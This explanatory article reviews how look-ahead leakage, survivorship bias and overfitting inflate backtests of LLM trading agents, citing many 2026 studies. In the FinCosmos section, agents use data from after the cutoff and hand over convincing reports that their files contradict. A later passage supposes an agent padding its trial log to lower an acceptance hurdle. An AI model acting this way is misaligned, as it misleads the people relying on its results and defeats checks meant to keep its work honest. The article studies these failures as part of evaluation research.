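If the training cutoff is known, a tester can help separate leakage from outdated knowledge by comparing the error on questions dated just before the cutoff with the error on those dated just after it. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. Knowledge should become outdated gradually, while memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there suggests leakage. If the error rises from 0.14 just before the cutoff to 0.18 just after it, the estimated leakage is 0.04.

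This requires honest error to change smoothly through the cutoff and the cutoff date to be right. The estimate applies only to questions close to that date, so using a jump measured in 2025 to correct a score for 2015 would require a further assumption about how honest error changes over the years between. The jump can also understate leakage, because training text is sparse for the last months before the cutoff and because the outcomes of some later events, such as an election with a clear favourite, are already nearly certain at the cutoff.

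The other source is a clean control model, one whose own training ended before the whole test period. The tester gives both models the same questions and compares how much their errors change, a method called difference-in-differences. For example:

| | Error before the audited model's cutoff | Error after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 0.14 | 0.20 | +0.06 |
| Clean control | 0.19 | 0.21 | +0.02 |

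The control has no memory of either period, so its rise of 0.02 reflects recency and changes in the questions. The audited model's error rose by 0.04 more than the control's, and this difference is the estimated leakage. Adding it gives a leakage-adjusted error of 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18. For a score such as accuracy, where higher is better, the tester subtracts the leakage instead.

The control doesn't have to be as good as the audited model, because only the changes in their errors matter. But the comparison is valid only if the two models' errors would change by the same amount without leakage. This is hard to satisfy because a control with an earlier cutoff is usually an older and weaker model. If the control is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the audited model's benefit from that knowledge will look like leakage.

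*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) offers independent support for using a clean reference. The study gave models only a date and asked whether US growth in that quarter had been above or below 2%. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen strong quarter above a weak one, so guessing should give 0.5. A small model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.64 overall and 0.60 on the years after 2011, which it could not have known about. Models apparently have general expectations about particular dates and periods that happen to match the outcomes, and a tester who used 0.5 as the baseline would have mistaken these expectations for memory.

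### A test with planted leakage

Zhang and Stadie tested their methods on models whose leakage they controlled. They made two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, and trained both on 95 million tokens of Wikipedia text mixed with news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. They removed the outcomes from the second copy's documents, so both copies gained recent knowledge of the topics but only the first learned the answers. The number of documents per question varied at random from 0 to 64.

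The model copy exposed to the outcomes did no better than the clean copy on questions without documents. Its squared error was lower than the clean copy's by about 0.01 with one document per question, about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. With 64 documents, the reduction was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula b₀w(2 − w) predicted the reduction well in seven of ten groups of questions but overestimated it on the hardest, where the model used the documents less.

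The jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052 for the contaminated copy and 0.012 for the clean one. The clean copy had benefited from recent knowledge, so its small jump supports the claim that recency alone does not produce a large one. But the 0.052 jump was about twice the true average gain per question, which was 0.024.

Part of the excess came from a general bias towards "no", which the contaminated copy picked up because "no" was the answer to 83% of the planted questions. The bias did little harm before the cutoff, when only about 18% of the answers were "yes", but it made forecasts worse after the cutoff, when about 36% were. A jump in error at the cutoff can therefore arise partly because contamination made later forecasts worse, as well as because it made earlier ones better. The planted documents were unusually concentrated, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary training.

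### Results for commercial and open models

The researchers then applied both methods to leading models whose training data they could not see. They measured jumps at the stated cutoffs of four models, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 for comparison. They also compared five models with GPT-5 on questions from before and after July 2025. They had chosen GPT-5 as the control in advance because its errors on clean questions followed a similar pattern to those of their main target, Qwen3.5. All five models did better on the earlier questions, but the gap was statistically significant only for MiniMax-M3.

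| Model | Method | Estimated leakage | 95% interval | Smallest effect the test could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Jump at cutoff | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Jump at cutoff | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | Jump at cutoff | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | Jump at cutoff | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5 | Control model | 0.020 | −0.063 to 0.074 | 0.098 |
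| Kimi K2.6 | Control model | −0.016 | −0.058 to 0.010 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Control model | −0.034 | −0.088 to 0.000 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | Control model | −0.031 | −0.076 to −0.002 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | Control model | 0.000 | −0.039 to 0.026 | 0.046 |

None of the estimates is significantly above zero, but this rules out little. The last column gives the effect size that each test would detect 80% of the time. For five of the nine tests, it is about as large as the 0.063 gain from 64 documents per question in the planted experiment, or larger. All nine tests would probably have missed that experiment's average gain of 0.024.

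The control comparison would also miss leakage if Qwen3.5 remembered the periods before and after July 2025 equally well. Its cutoff is known only as 2026, so its training text may cover questions from both periods. The estimate also depends on the choice of control. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate for Qwen3.5 rose from 0.020 to 0.055, as one would expect from a control that is too weak.

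Zhang and Stadie found one positive result when they compared GPT-5.5 with a better reference, the forecasts archived by ForecastBench. Models submitted these forecasts before the answers were known, so the forecasts cannot contain leakage. The comparison used GPT-5.5's later answers and the archived forecasts of two related models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage dropped by 0.078 at its stated cutoff, with an interval from 0.057 to 0.124. The smaller estimate in the table used control models with cutoffs in January 2026. Those models may have memorized the same outcomes as GPT-5.5, which would have hidden part of the effect.

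This is reasonable evidence of leakage, but it rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. Jumps of up to 0.048 also appeared at some dates with no cutoff. Moving the assumed cutoff 60 days earlier gave a jump of −0.017. A single jump in December should have given about 0.042, although only 18 questions remained before the earlier date. The planted experiment also suggests that the average gain per question may be well below the measured jump.

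The method gave clearer results on programming problems. LiveCodeBench collects contest problems with their release dates, and earlier research had found contamination in it. After adjusting for changes in problem difficulty, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model showed a significant drop at any other date tested.

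The researchers had less success with newer models on the same benchmark. Two showed no effect, and DeepSeek-V3 had larger drops at two earlier dates than at its own cutoff. GPT-5's estimate was −11.9 points, and leakage that helps the model can't explain a negative estimate. The control models had improved more than GPT-5 on later problems, which violated the assumption that they would all change equally. When the researchers tried to turn GPT-4o's jump into a correction for its whole score, they got anything from −10.5 to +17.2 points depending on the curve they fitted, so they reported only the jump.

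Even less data is available for economic forecasting. Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether knowledge of later events gave models an advantage in estimating current US growth from central bank documents. The estimated advantage was a few percent of the forecast error. With only 50 quarters of data, the test could not reliably detect an advantage smaller than 8.8% to 13.1%.

### How much of Profit Mirage still stands

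The falls of 51% to 62% in *Profit Mirage* combine the effects of memorization, outdated knowledge, possible overfitting by the agents' designers, differences between the two markets, and luck, so they don't measure leakage alone. The paper's evidence that GPT-4o had memorized share prices is much stronger, and is a good reason to distrust the 2021 returns. But it doesn't show how much of those returns came from memorization.

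Zhang and Stadie's methods would be hard to apply to the same agents. To measure a jump, researchers would have to compare returns from just before and just after October 2023. With 90 days on each side, the difference between the two Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 2.8, so only a very large effect would be detectable. A clean control for 2021 would need a model whose training ended before April 2021, and any such model is far weaker than GPT-4o. Using the agents' forecasts for many individual stocks, instead of their overall returns, would at least provide more data.

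Comparing results on the same dates, as Wang's named and blind runs do, is more practical because it doesn't require two periods to be alike. Hiding names mattered greatly for one of Wang's agents and little for most of the others. Some of the five agents in *Profit Mirage* therefore plausibly owed much of their 2021 profit to memory, but the paper can't show which ones.

Whatever caused the fall, the 2024 results are the better guide for someone deciding whether to use an agent, because a live agent always works after its model's cutoff. The cause matters more to the developer. A newer model can update outdated knowledge, but profits that came from remembering the outcome will not return in live trading.

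## How can the simulated past itself be wrong?

*Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) distinguishes between the date a piece of data describes, called its reference time, and the date someone could first have read it, called its availability. For example, the statistical office publishes March inflation in April, so a simulator that sorts data by the month they describe will show the figure to an agent several weeks early. This data-timing leakage would occur even if the agent's model had memorized nothing.

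A simulation can also use a list of companies compiled after the simulated date, which causes survivorship bias. This error, too, can occur even if the model remembers nothing from after that date.

### A headline published at 16:05

Suppose a company reports strong earnings at 16:05 New York time, five minutes after the market closes. Its shares closed at $100 and open the next morning at $105. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so the report is paired with the $100 close. A strategy that trades at the close buys at $100 on news that was not yet public, and gains 5% overnight. An investor who waited for the next open would have paid $105.

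Wang measured this error on the 2026 data in rta-bench-1, using a simple rule. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat expectations or raised its outlook, and bets against the stock after a miss or a cut. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when the simulation matched headlines by date and traded from close to close, but lost 6.7 basis points per trade when it showed headlines only after publication and traded from the next open.

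Nearly all of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on these headlines earned an average of 103.0 basis points when matched by date, but lost 8.3 when matched by publication time. The first figure implies that the other date-matched trades lost money on average. The effect is strongest for earnings news because companies often report in the evening. Of the headlines with new earnings information, 39% appeared after the close, compared with 1% of those about analysts' ratings.

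The price at which an order fills matters as much as the early news. Wang also showed the evening's headlines too early to agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but still filled their orders at the next open. Across 18 pairs of runs, the difference in return between these agents and agents with correctly timed news was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −4.4 to 1.9. By the next open, the price already reflected the headlines, so seeing them early gave no measurable advantage.

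Publication times are often incomplete. When a time is uncertain, rta-bench-1 releases the news late rather than early, so a headline with a date but no time becomes available at the end of that day. This may hide some news that an agent could have used, but an agent can't profit from that error the way it can from seeing news before it was published.

### Which timing errors matter

A backtest can contain many small timing errors at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. In *When Alpha Disappears* (May 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues changed one convention at a time. In their correct version, a forecasting model uses data up to one day's close and buys at the next day's open. They tested six kinds of model, none of them a language model, on large US and Chinese stocks from 2016 to 2024. The models ranged from a simple momentum rule to a transformer trained on prices.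 Each portfolio held the top tenth of stocks by forecast and paid trading costs.

| Convention changed | What the backtest does wrong | Change in yearly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Centred features | Rolling averages include the three days after the decision | +4.7 to +21.8 (zero for momentum) |
| Same-day-open fills | The day's high, low, close and volume inform an order filled that morning | +4.3 to +26.2 |
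| Same-day-close fills | Orders fill at the close that the model has just used | −0.31 to +0.48 |
| Full-sample normalization | The averages used to rescale the inputs come from the whole record | −0.14 to +0.38 |
| Future-informed graph | Links between stocks come from returns on both sides of the date | −0.23 to +0.37 |

The ranges cover both markets, all six models and two forecast horizons. Without any errors, the Sharpe ratios were between −0.20 and 0.93. The first two errors therefore had by far the largest effects, while the other three made little difference and sometimes made results worse.

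The two large errors give the model information about future returns. A centred average includes returns from days on which the portfolio will hold the stock, and a model given today's close can easily pick what to buy at this morning's open. The first error didn't affect the momentum rule, which doesn't use those averages, but the second still raised its Sharpe ratio by 5.4 to 6.3. Rescaling an input with slightly wrong averages has a smaller effect because it hardly changes which stocks rank highest.

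A Sharpe ratio of 20 is so implausible that most testers would look for a bug. A milder version of the same error, affecting a few stocks or an occasional headline, could be more dangerous because it might raise the ratio from 0.5 to a believable 1.5.

The effects may also be larger with other data. Filling orders at the same day's close did little harm here because the models had only prices and volumes up to that close. In Wang's headline rule, the signal included news from after the close, and the same kind of fill created the entire profit.

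### Search engines and revised figures

Letting an agent search the web adds another source of leakage. A tester can tell a search engine to return only pages from before the simulated date, but the filter is unreliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked Google's filter on 393 forecasting questions with known answers and DuckDuckGo's on 389. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one returned page contained major information from after the cutoff. Pages directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

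The leaks occurred because site owners update old pages without changing the date, pages link to newer stories, and some dates are wrong. Missing information can also reveal an answer. If an updated list of a company's chief executives has no new name after 2021, an agent can infer that the chief executive stayed.

Forecasts that used leak-free pages had a squared error of 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. With pages that strongly suggested or revealed the answer, the error fell to 0.10. Leaks were more common for cutoffs in 2021 and 2022 than for later ones, probably because older pages have had more time to change. A long backtest is therefore likely to leak most in its earliest years.

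Even after a tester removes updated pages, a search engine can reveal later events because it ranks old pages using what people care about now. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of searching for "October 7" among pages from before 2022. The top results featured conflict in the Middle East, while a search for "June 18" returned ordinary pages about the date. Even if every page in the first search was truly old, the selection would still hint at the attack of October 2023. Frozen copies of the web help only if the tester also ranks the pages without using later information.

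Revisions to economic data leak later information into a simulation. The first official estimate showed the US economy shrinking at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, but later revisions put the rate at more than 8%. An agent replaying early 2009 with today's figures would see a far deeper recession than the statistics showed at the time. Restated company accounts cause the same problem.

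### Randomly chosen validation days

An agent that builds its own forecasting model can also deceive itself. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) describes a test in which agents predicted how futures contracts would rank by volatility-adjusted return over the next 20 trading days. The data hid dates and contract names, so the agents could hardly draw on memories of particular markets. Each agent could hold back part of its data to check its model, a step called validation.

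If the agent picks the validation days at random, Tuesday may be in the training data and Wednesday in the validation data. Their 20-day returns share 19 of 20 daily returns, and their inputs are nearly the same, so a model can do well on Wednesday by repeating what it learned for Tuesday. Purged cross-validation removes this kind of overlap in returns.

EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026) reports a large effect on agents' scores, measured as the rank correlation between predicted and actual returns. In 26 of 28 runs with random validation days, the validation score was more than 0.2 higher than the score on four later periods that the agents never saw. In 115 runs with validation days in chronological order, the median was 0.009 lower than on the later periods. When the instructions required a gap between groups of days, no run overstated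 its score by more than 0.049.

An error of 0.2 is very large in this field, where a rank correlation of 0.05 can be worth trading on. The final scores remained valid because Everesteer, which ran the tests, kept the later periods private. If it had published the agents' own validation scores instead, most of the skill it reported would have been illusory.

### Replaying the agent with a different future

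Unlike leakage from a model's memory, data-timing leakage can be detected by changing the data that comes later. If the simulator is correct, nothing that happens after 14 March can affect what the agent sees on 14 March. Wang's check replaces every price and headline after a chosen day, the cut, with random ones. It then replays the agent's recorded replies and compares everything the agent would have seen up to the cut with the original. Any difference, even a single character, means that later data has leaked. Using the recorded replies keeps the agent's trades the same and avoids paying for new model calls.

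Wang tested the check by planting four leaks in the simulator: headlines matched by calendar date, the next day's returns added to the agent's data, headline times read four hours early, and one headline in twenty dated three days early. With four recorded runs in each of three periods, this made 48 cases.

The check initially missed 12 of the 48 leaks. It placed its cuts 30%, 55% and 80% of the way through each period, but the agents made decisions only after every fifth close. In 2026 none of the cuts fell on a decision day, so the check missed leaks that lasted a single day. When Wang moved each cut to the nearest decision day, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms on the unaltered simulator.

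The check compares what the agent sees, so it could pass a simulator that shows the right news but fills orders at an old price. It would also miss a revised growth figure stored under its original date, or a list of companies chosen with hindsight, because randomizing later prices doesn't alter either one.

### A formal definition

Fonseca turns the same idea into a definition, called temporal non-interference. Let D and D′ be two versions of history. A backtest is free of look-ahead bias if, for every time t and every such pair,

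if D and D′ contain the same data available by time t, then the decision at t is the same in both

The term "non-interference" comes from computer security, where a program has this property if its secret inputs cannot affect its public outputs. Here the secret input is the future and the public output is the trading decision. The definition covers every cut and every possible future, but Wang's check tries only a few cuts and random futures, so a failed comparison proves that a leak exists, while no number of successful ones can rule it out.

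Fonseca also proves that no program can certify every possible backtest. The difficulty arises when values in the data determine when other data become available. For example, a simulator might release tomorrow's price only if some arbitrary calculation eventually finishes, and no general method can predict whether it will. Ordinary backtests can use fixed schedules, with closing prices released at the close and inflation figures released on a published calendar. For these, Fonseca provides a checker that examines the code without running it and takes time proportional to the code's length.

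The checker caught all 33 planted leaks. A detector that compares two runs missed 18, and one that compares results from differently divided data missed all 33. Fonseca designed both the checker and the test cases, so these results are better evidence that the theory works than of how common such leaks are. The checker also rejects some harmless code that it cannot analyse, and its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the publication times it receives.

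### Do AI reviewers notice?

A cheaper option is to ask a language model to review the code. *AQuA*, by Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), records a case in which this failed. In an early version of their system, one agent wrote inputs for a trading model and another checked them for look-ahead bias. The first agent proposed a ratio that was supposed to measure trading so far that day, and the reviewer approved it. The code computed

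volume from the open until now ÷ volume for the whole day

The ratio of shares traded so far to the day's total can't be calculated until the close, when the total is known. Suppose one million shares have traded by 11:00. If the ratio is 0.5, two million will trade that day, and if it is 0.1, ten million will. Anyone who sees a low ratio at 11:00 can therefore tell that heavy trading is coming, and heavy trading often accompanies a large price move.

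The researchers became suspicious because the model scored far higher than models with similar inputs usually do, and a manual audit found the error. They concluded that the reviewer, like the first agent, had judged the idea behind the ratio instead of checking which data the code used. Their later system lets agents combine only approved operations, each of which reads only current or past data, so any combination of them does too. This gives the agents less freedom, but it doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention.

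*Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI reviewers miss leaks, using 48 pairs of artificial backtests that were identical except for one planted flaw. When it wasn't given a list of possible flaws, DeepSeek V4 Flash found 35 of the 48 flawed programs, but it also flagged 45 of the 48 correct ones. It caught every obvious case of look-ahead and survivorship bias in the code, but only one of six cases in which a preprocessing step used the full sample.

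Better instructions helped greatly. When the researchers listed the possible flaws and told the models that correct backtests were common, DeepSeek found all 48 flaws and raised no false alarms. GPT-4o mini also found all 48, but still flagged 38 correct programs. The success is partly artificial because the list included every flaw in the test, and real backtests may contain errors that aren't on any list.

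Full-sample preprocessing, the flaw that DeepSeek usually missed, was nearly harmless in *When Alpha Disappears*. But the volume ratio in *AQuA*, also a rescaling error, produced a large false signal. A reviewer therefore has to check what information each calculation reveals rather than ignore all rescaling errors.

### Backtests that agents build themselves

An agent asked to test an investment idea may have to find the data and write the simulator itself. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) created *FinCosmos* to grade such work. A simulated user has a strategy in mind, reveals its details only when asked, and sets a date after which the agent may use no data. Programs then check the delivered files and reject them if they contain even one row of data from after the cutoff. Every trade must also come on a later date than the signal that caused it.

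The researchers ran 150 sessions with four agents and a language model without tools, and accepted none of them. Of the 120 sessions with agents, 55 kept all data within the cutoff and 63 passed the check on the order of signals and trades. Some of the others failed because the agent delivered nothing the programs could check, not because it used future data. No agent delivered trades that reproduced its reported returns.

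The simulated user was nevertheless satisfied in 35 sessions. In 15 of these, the agent had used data from after the cutoff or filled a trade before its signal. Seventeen of the 35 would have been accepted if only the criteria judged by a language model had counted. The reports were convincing, and the errors were visible only in the files.

Strict rules and short deadlines partly explain the zero acceptance rate. Two sessions would have passed without two demanding completeness checks. 70% of the agents' turns ran into a five-minute limit. An agent that kept notes on its graded attempts passed all ten tasks, after a median of 34.5 sessions per task.

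### Companies missing from the past

Even with correct timing, a simulated market is wrong if it leaves out companies that failed, such as Lehman Brothers. Their stocks were delisted, or removed from the exchange, which also happens when a company is taken over or falls below the exchange's requirements.

Using today's index members for past years also adds winning stocks too early. Tesla joined the S&P 500 in December 2020, after its shares had risen about eightfold that year. If a backtest starts in January 2020 with today's index members, the agent can buy Tesla before the rise that helped put it in the index.

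Wang's benchmark shows how large the effect can be. Its 56 companies are among today's largest. Holding equal amounts of all of them returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Equal weighting probably doesn't explain the gap, since an equally weighted version of the whole index returned about 13% that year. In 2026, which is too recent for hindsight to have much effect, the 56 stocks returned 11.4% and the fund 12.1%.

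An agent that picked from these 56 at random would have looked highly skilled in 2020. Wang's agents showed the same pattern across all three periods. Over the 20 trading days after a decision, the stocks they bought beat the fund by 1.01% on average, and the stocks they sold beat it by 0.94%.

Comparing an agent with random choices from the same list, as Wang does, removes much of this advantage but not all of it, because some strategies gain more from hindsight than others. For example, buying after a sharp fall is safer when every company on the list is known to have recovered.

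Data that leaves out failures can also create false evidence of lasting skill, as Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann, Roger Ibbotson and Stephen Ross showed for investment funds in 1992. Suppose 100 cautious funds match the market every year, while 100 risky funds each have an equal chance of beating it or trailing it by 20 percentage points. Any fund that trails the market closes. After two years, the 100 cautious funds and about 25 risky ones remain, and each of those 25 has beaten the market twice by luck.

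In the surviving records, every fund that won in the first year also won in the second, and the average fund beat the market by 4 points a year. In reality, the average fund only matched the market, and a first-year winner was as likely to lose as to win the next year. The bias therefore favours risk-taking. A simulator without bankruptcies makes an AI agent's concentrated bets look safer than they are.

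*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimates of the distortion for funds range from 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year. The 2020 gap in Wang's data was much larger because the list contained only 56 of the most successful companies. Even *When Alpha Disappears* has this weakness. At least 422 of the 439 stocks kept in its US data traded on any given day, so few companies can have disappeared during the period. This probably matters little for its comparisons, since both versions of each backtest use the same stocks.

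### FINSABER

Li, Kim and colleagues built a testing system called FINSABER to find out whether the reported success of language-model strategies would hold up in a fairer test. Earlier studies had mostly used short periods and a few famous stocks. FinMem was tested on five stocks for six months, FinAgent on six stocks for six months, and TradingAgents on three stocks for three months.

The researchers first reran FinMem and FinAgent on Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft from October 2022 to April 2023, the period in which earlier work had reported success. FinMem's original paper reported a 61.8% return on Tesla, but in the new runs FinMem returned 19.9% with GPT-4o mini and 5.3% with GPT-4o. Both beat holding Tesla, which lost 20.5%, but FinMem had no consistent advantage on the other three stocks.

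The extended test covered 2004–2024, or as much of that period as each stock's history allowed. FinMem still did slightly better on Tesla than buying and holding the stock, earning 42.2% a year against 37.8%. On Netflix it earned 12.6% a year, compared with 23.9% for buying and holding. On Amazon and Microsoft, simple strategies also matched or beat the agents.

These four stocks are still all winners, so the last test used historical members of the S&P 500, including companies later delisted. At the start of each period, a fixed method chose stocks from the index's members at the time. One method picked five at random, and another picked those with the strongest recent returns (momentum). Each trading strategy then traded the chosen stocks one at a time. Depending on the method, the test covered 63 to 91 different companies.

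| Strategy | Random five: Sharpe ratio | Random five: yearly return | Momentum: Sharpe ratio | Momentum: yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 6.7% | 0.38 | 9.9% |
| ARIMA, a standard statistical forecast | 0.26 | 6.9% | 0.54 | 13.3% |
| FinMem | −0.25 | −0.1% | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.10 | 14.0% |

The choice of stocks mattered more than the choice of strategy. Buying and holding the four famous companies earned an average of 22% a year, compared with 6.7% for the random selection. FinAgent had the highest return of any strategy on the momentum stocks, but with large losses along the way and a low Sharpe ratio. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha with any selection method.

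FinMem and FinAgent tended to hold too little stock in rising markets and too much in falling ones. For these two designs, at least, this contradicts the hope that a language model would recognize risk and move to safer assets. FinMem also traded excessively, and its commissions were five to nine times as high as FinAgent's relative to account size.

Models such as GPT-4o were trained on text about most of the period, which should have made the test easier. The researchers did not adjust for this, and the agents still fell short. That strengthens the case against the earlier claims, although remembered facts can also distract a model. The evidence covers only two agents running on models that are now old, and newer models could do better.

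FINSABER changed the stocks, the length of the test and the market conditions together, so it can't show how much of the original success came from survivorship and how much from luck. The distinction hardly matters for judging the claims, because the advantage disappeared when the test became broader.

### Agents missing from the record

Agents can disappear from the record just as companies do. Suppose 200 teams each build one worthless agent and test it for a year. Their Sharpe ratios will average zero, with a standard deviation of about 1. If only teams with a positive result publish, readers will see about 100 agents with an average ratio of 0.8. About ten will have a deflated Sharpe ratio above 0.95, even though each team correctly reports a single trial. Readers can't detect the problem from any team's log of trials, because the missing results belong to other teams.

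The models behind the agents disappear too. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, for example, so nobody can buy access to repeat older experiments with it. Vendors usually withdraw a model because they have a better one, not because it lost money in trading, so withdrawals need not make the remaining agents look better on average. But they do prevent old claims from being retested. Wang's benchmark partly avoids this problem by storing every reply, so anyone can recompute a run's trades and score after the model is gone, but not find out how the agent would have traded in another period.

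Unpublished code has the same effect. Li, Kim and colleagues list nine language-model strategies but found public code for only three. They re-tested two, FinMem and FinAgent, as complete trading agents, and both failed. The claims for most of the other strategies have therefore never been tested this way.

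## What happens when agents search for strategies themselves?

An AI agent can also search for strategies itself, by proposing a rule, backtesting it and revising it based on the result, hundreds of times in a night. Programmers already use such loops to improve machine-learning models. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent edits a training program, runs it for five minutes and keeps the edit if the score improved. This works because a model that scores better on validation data is usually a better model. But a strategy often scores better in a backtest by luck, so in finance the same loop tends to accumulate changes that only happened to suit the historical data.

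Agents can test many strategies with little effort, which makes overfitting more likely. They also base each revision on earlier results, so nobody can list the trials in advance, and small gains from luck can accumulate.

The model's training data also includes descriptions of strategies that other people selected on the same history. Xia and colleagues describe agents that take their ideas from academic papers and libraries of known factors. Suppose such an agent's first proposal is to buy stocks that rose over the past year. People found that rule by searching the same US prices for decades, but the agent's log will show one trial. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (Zheng, 2026) cites a study that retested 452 published patterns in stock returns and found that 65% did not meet even the ordinary significance threshold. Nobody knows how many other patterns researchers tested but never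 published.

### Counting the trials

The prompt, model, memory settings, tools, seed, stock list and dates can all vary in an agent study. A result counts as a trial even if only the agent has seen it. A proposal that fails to run doesn't count, because it produces no score to base a choice on.

Suppose a team tries every combination of 8 prompts, 3 models, memory on or off, 2 sets of tools, 2 stock lists and 2 test periods, which makes 8 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 384 configurations. With 5 seeds each, that is 1,920 runs. The team has 384 trials if it averages the seeds before comparing configurations, or 1,920 if it reports the best single run.

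A team that tunes one choice at a time tries only 14 configurations: 8 prompts, 2 more models, and 1 alternative for each of the other four choices. Over a one-year test, the best of 14 independent trials of worthless strategies has an average Sharpe ratio of 1.7, compared with 3.0 for the best of 384 and 3.4 for the best of 1,920. Overlap between configurations lowers all three figures, but a reader who sees only the winning setup can't tell which figure is the closest benchmark for it.

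### A search with a complete log

*What survives honest evaluation?*, by the independent researcher Eray Gençay, describes an experiment in which the number of trials an agent ran determined how good its results had to be. The automatic log described earlier supplied this count for the deflated Sharpe ratio. The agent couldn't write code, so it built each strategy from an approved list of inputs and portfolio rules, none of which used future data.

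The stock searches covered 453 large US companies. The agent chose strategies using data from 2017 to 2021, and Gençay tested them on data from 2022 to 2025. A separate search covered 39 funds holding stocks, bonds, gold and other assets, using 2007 to 2016 for selection and 2017 to 2025 for testing. All results include trading costs.

| Search | Winner's Sharpe ratio, in-sample | Held-out Sharpe ratio | Deflated Sharpe ratio | PBO |
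|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, stocks, 100 proposals | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stocks, 100 proposals | 0.44 | −0.33 | 0.18 | 51% |
| GPT-4.1, stocks, five short searches | – | 0.59 to 0.70 | 0.15 to 0.29 | – |
| GPT-4.1, funds | 0.37 | −0.23 | – | 80% |

None of the agents' strategies passed. The one that looked most promising traded against recent price moves, taking trading volume into account. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks. That exceeded the hurdle of 1.21 set by the 102 logged trials, but not by enough for the deflated score to reach 0.95. Over the next four years the strategy earned 4.7% in total, while holding the stocks earned 40.8%. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) did not reveal the problem because most of the other candidates lost money, so the strategy still ranked high after its profits disappeared.

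Passive investments did pass, so the procedure doesn't reject everything. Over the nine held-out years, an S&P 500 fund had a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 (95% interval 0.24 to 1.53), and an equal mix of the 39 funds had 0.71 (95% interval 0.07 to 1.46). But these results come from exposure to rising markets, so they don't show that the procedure can detect skill.

For the five short stock searches, "rejected" means only "unproven". All five winners made money on the held-out data, with ratios close to the S&P 500 fund's 0.67 over the same four years. A ratio of 0.67 over four years is only 1.3 standard errors above zero, so the fund would have been unproven too.

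### Why a leak passes

Gençay also planted a strategy that had access to the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in-sample and 51.5 on the held-out data, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00. Gençay reports that the strategy also passed the PBO test, but gives no figure.

The strategy is bound to pass both tests, because they measure whether a lead is due to luck, and this lead comes from seeing the next day's return. No realistic number of worthless trials would produce a ratio of 35, and the strategy keeps its rank because the next day's return is equally useful in every part of the record. A holdout doesn't help if the simulator leaks there too. The profit disappears only in live trading, where the next day's return isn't available.

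A Sharpe ratio of 35 would raise suspicion, but a leak that produces a smaller ratio can go unnoticed. As calculated earlier, a ratio of 1 over twenty years passes the deflated Sharpe test with up to about 240 trials, whether it comes from skill or from a leak.

Strict tests for luck can make leaks more common among the strategies that pass. In one of Zhang's searches, only 1 of 138 hypotheses about bitcoin contracts on the prediction market Kalshi passed, and it used trading volume from the same time window whose outcome it was predicting. When a test removes nearly all the lucky strategies and there are few good ones to find, a leak may be the most likely explanation for any strategy that passes.

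### When a complete log is not enough

Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, applied the correction during the search. After every trial, the system recalculated the hurdle from the number of trials so far and the spread of their Sharpe ratios, and accepted a strategy only if it cleared that hurdle. Of the 37 searches with the hurdle, 36 ended with no discovery, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. The held-out results could not rule out a true Sharpe ratio of zero in any group, so the hurdle affected the agents' reports more than the quality of the strategies they found.

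An agent can lower this hurdle even if it reports every trial. Suppose 20 trials have a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a hurdle of 0.95. The agent then adds 80 strategies that all score exactly the average. The larger number of trials alone would raise the hurdle by a third, but the standard deviation falls to 0.22, so the hurdle drops to 0.55. Gençay proposes setting a minimum for the standard deviation in advance or never letting the hurdle fall. Using the theoretical variance also avoids the problem.

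The same study found that 100 logged trials behaved like 6 to 8 independent ones. If this also held for the earlier search by GPT-4.1, and the spread stayed the same, the hurdle for its best strategy would fall from 1.21 to about 0.66. The strategy's deflated score would rise from 0.86 to about 0.99, so it would have passed even though it later earned almost nothing.

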